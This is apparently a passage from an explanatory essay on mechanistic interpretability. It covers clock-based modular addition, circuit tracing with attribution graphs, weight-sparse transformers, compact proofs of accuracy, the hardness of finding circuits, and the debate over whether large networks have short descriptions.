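1. Place each number on a circle by turning 14/113 of a full turn for every unit. Ignoring whole turns, 70 ends up at 76/113 of a turn and 60 at 49/113.
2. Add the two turns. The result is 125/113, which is the same position as 12/113.
3. Compare this position with that of every possible answer. The number 17 is also at 12/113, so it matches exactly.

The network has no direct way to add angles, so it represents each position by a sine and a cosine and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

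cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(2π × 14 × (a + b − c) / 113), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

With a single circle, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. The wrong answer 25 is at 11/113 of a turn, right next to the right answer, 17, and scores 0.998 against 17's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. On the second circle, 17 and 25 are almost opposite each other, and 25 scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

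Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. The network's last step relies on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Keeping only those ten cut the network's loss by half, and removing them made it do worse than guessing. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula involving a single circle. Replacing those neurons' activity with the formula did not change the network's accuracy.

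*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this account did not explain how the layer of neurons carries out the multiplication in the trigonometric formula. Other networks trained on the same sums can use a different method, which researchers call the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which the training settings affected which kind of mechanism a network learned.

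Networks that multiply on the same kind of clock seemed to use a less readable method, because researchers who looked for circles found nearly all the possible ones in use at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had been looking at the numbers in the wrong order. On a clock with seven hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, you can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock, the same as 12. When the numbers are arranged by their exponents, the network is doing addition, and only a few circles matter. A network that seems to have no short description may therefore have one that nobody has found yet.

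### Tracing one answer through a large model

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyze one tiny network that did one task. Anthropic's circuit tracing, the method behind the finding about how Claude added 36 and 59, is meant to automate some of this work for language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a stand-in for the model. It replaces the original neurons with many more features and is trained to reproduce the neurons' output while keeping very few features active at once. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for a typical token.

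The researchers then choose a prompt and draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. A graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the ones with little influence. By default, this leaves about a tenth of the features, and the graph then explains about 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour. The researchers label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

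Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence, although the graph also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

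In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best stand-in chose the same next token as the original in about 50 per cent of cases. The tests used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they add whatever the stand-in got wrong back into the calculation as unexplained "error nodes". This guarantees that the answer matches the original's, so they still have to intervene on the original model to find out whether it works the way the graph suggests.

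Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. One cause of failure is that the method doesn't explain *attention*, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. When a multiple-choice question asked what year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. In the graph for a garbled malware request, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

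Features are also less like fixed components than the word "feature" suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger stand-in models split the prediction of "during" among even more specialised features.

These graphs are closer to explaining a decision than to explaining the whole model, since each covers one token of one response. The stand-in also has fixed connections between features that apply to every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to interpret. Because millions of features share the same channels, many are strongly connected even though they are never active together. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let other researchers draw the graphs for models that anyone can download (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). The tools make the method easier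 to check but don't remove these limits.

### Networks trained to have readable circuits

Developers can train a network to have a simpler structure from the start instead of untangling it after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers trained the networks on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark.

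For each task, a program looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task while holding everything else at its average activity. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention component uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the text ends. Removing this circuit badly damaged the network's performance on the task.

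Another circuit determines whether to close a list of numbers with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. Suppose it treats one opening bracket among ten tokens, an average of 0.1, as a simple list, and two among ten, an average of 0.2, as a list inside a list. Two brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the circuit would treat a long nested list as a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full network made it, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on inputs outside the original task is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label on a neuron.

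For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller and easier to read but its predictions worse. Enlarging the network without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one might cost $10 billion or more. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way. They suggest training sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, or using a sparse model to study how an ordinary one handles a narrow but important task.

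The three circuits interpreted by hand were chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. More recent work suggests that sparse networks can be understood beyond such favourable cases. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks. Explaining weights individually still leaves much of what they do together unexplained.

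### Using a proof to measure understanding

Researchers need a way to measure how well they understand a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose measuring this by how short a proof of the network's accuracy the researchers' explanation makes possible.

The networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to give the largest, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A person can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them, without knowing how it works. Understanding how it works makes it possible to skip most of the cases. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copy the number with the most weight. If the largest number is 30 and the next is 21, the 30 gets roughly 70,000 times as much weight, so there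 is little need to check inputs like this individually.

The proof has to assume the worst about anything that the explanation leaves out. A vague or mistaken explanation therefore leads either to a long proof or to a weak guarantee. The table gives averages for 151 networks:

| What the proof makes use of | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the network works | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
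| The network's division into three separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| A fuller account of how it finds the largest number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker because it relies on an account that is only approximately true of the network. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account tended to give stronger guarantees.

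This method is mainly useful for testing explanations, since a test on a few thousand random inputs would more easily give a good estimate of a network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can assess explanations from any source for both accuracy and simplicity. Winter and colleagues worried about relying on whether people find explanations convincing, and this method doesn't depend on that.

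The method handles small errors poorly. Suppose an account of a network is slightly wrong in 100 places, and each error could raise or lower the output by 1. If the errors are independent, they will mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 10. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors don't all change the output in the same direction. Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case allowances could become so large that the guarantee was worthless, even for a network with one layer. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why the errors cancel. If so, a short description of a large network could be nearly right even though nobody could give a short proof that it is.

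### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a small circuit exists, finding it may be hard. A layer with 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² possible subsets, far more than any computer could try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that, for many versions of the problem, no efficient method works on every network, given standard assumptions in computer science. Accepting an approximately correct answer often doesn't help. Some more modest questions about circuits are easier.

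A related problem is finding the smallest network that does roughly the same job as a given one. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (October 2026) proves that this is hard in the worst case, even for networks with a single input. The proof uses networks that need either no hidden neurons or at least three, and just telling these two cases apart is as hard as any NP-complete problem.

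These results, like those on finding the shortest reason for one decision, are about worst cases. Trained networks may be easier, and researchers can do useful work without the smallest circuit. Gao and colleagues used a program that isn't guaranteed to find it, and they removed some leftover parts by hand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers automated searches with provable guarantees. A program can, for instance, look for a circuit that would stop working without any one of its parts, which is a weaker requirement than being the smallest.

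More than one description can meet a weaker requirement. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits is that different methods of analysis can give different circuits for the same behaviour. Two auditors could each show a lender a small circuit that passes the usual tests, but disagree about how the model makes its decisions.

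### Do large networks have short descriptions?

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken assumption. They think complex systems may have no short description in terms of their smallest parts, and that people should study networks from the top down, through larger patterns in their activity. They also say that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. Two months earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to Anthropic's stand-in models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful and expected something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years.

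The critics' claim that there has been no insight is too strong, since the bracket circuit predicted a mistake that ordinary networks also make, and the swap from Texas to California worked as expected. Their doubt that short descriptions are possible has much better support, including from people who do this research. Lindsey and colleagues write that faithfully describing the model's mechanisms apparently takes "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

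In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue that for now people best understand a network through a short description of how it develops and learns: its architecture, the goal of its training and the rule that adjusts its weights. They leave open whether anyone will find a compact description of what a trained network does, which may exist for some systems but not others.

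This description gives people a real kind of understanding. It can explain, for example, why a model trained on past loan officers' decisions would repeat their prejudices. But it isn't as short as it looks, because it has to include the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact", and suggests that there are more compact ways to describe trained networks than those found so far. Knowing how a network was trained also doesn't tell people what it learned. For example, nobody discovered that the addition network used circles by reading its training code.

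Neel Nanda, who worked out the addition network's method, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that has given up on complete understanding. He told 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he didn't expect anyone to understand a model well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. At the end of 2025, his team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on tasks that stand in for them.

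Simple tools are often enough for this. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to detect one thing, such as whether a request is harmful. *Steering* means adding a direction to that activity to change what the model does. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic on whether Claude recognises that someone is testing it, in which simple steering worked better than complicated methods.

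*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to keeping the tools of the older programme but judging them by whether they improve some chosen measure. The objection is strong if the goal is a faithful explanation, because a tool can be useful without being faithful, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted words. If a probe detects an applicant's neighbourhood in a lender's network, the lender learns that the information is there, but not whether the network uses it. But if the lender only wants a warning when something is wrong, a reliable probe may be all it needs.

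Defenders of the ambitious programme think it is too early to give up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. The addition network fits this description well because it does use the circles to compute its answers. It is weaker evidence about a language model, which has to handle many facts and habits of speech that don't follow from any one principle.

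Lindsey and colleagues make a more practical case. They describe their method as a stepping stone that they expect to replace, but say it can find things nobody thought to test for. When they studied how Claude completes a rhyming couplet, they expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before that line began. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A probe could have confirmed this only if someone had already thought to look for it. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the method may have missed it, or the model may not have planned.

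### Descriptions that only an AI can use

An accurate description of a large model might be far too long for people to understand. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and that researchers may need AI systems to make sense of them. Ameisen and colleagues say that people must be able to understand features, but that in future it may be enough for an AI to understand them.

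Whether this would count as human understanding depends on what understanding is. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that understanding is a kind of compression. Someone understands a thing to the extent that they can work out a lot about it from a small amount of information held in mind. On this account, understanding belongs to whoever can use the description, so if an AI could predict a network's behaviour from a description of ten million features, the AI would understand the network but its owners would not.

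Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "ultimately a human project" and say their methods are useful only if people can understand and trust them. But trust may be possible without much understanding. If an AI wrote a compact proof that a network is 95 per cent accurate, an ordinary program could check it, and people could rely on the result even if nobody could follow the proof. Mathematicians are in much the same position with the computer proof of the four-colour theorem.

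An AI could also answer people's questions. Suppose a regulator asks whether applicants' names affect a lender's model, and the AI replies that they do and identifies the features responsible. Durán and Jongsma's worry about using one opaque program to explain another applies here, but an engineer can test this answer by removing those features and running the model again. The regulator would then know something true and important about the model. But people can't ask about influences they don't suspect, so to learn of those, the regulator would have to rely on the AI to choose which of its millions of findings to mention.
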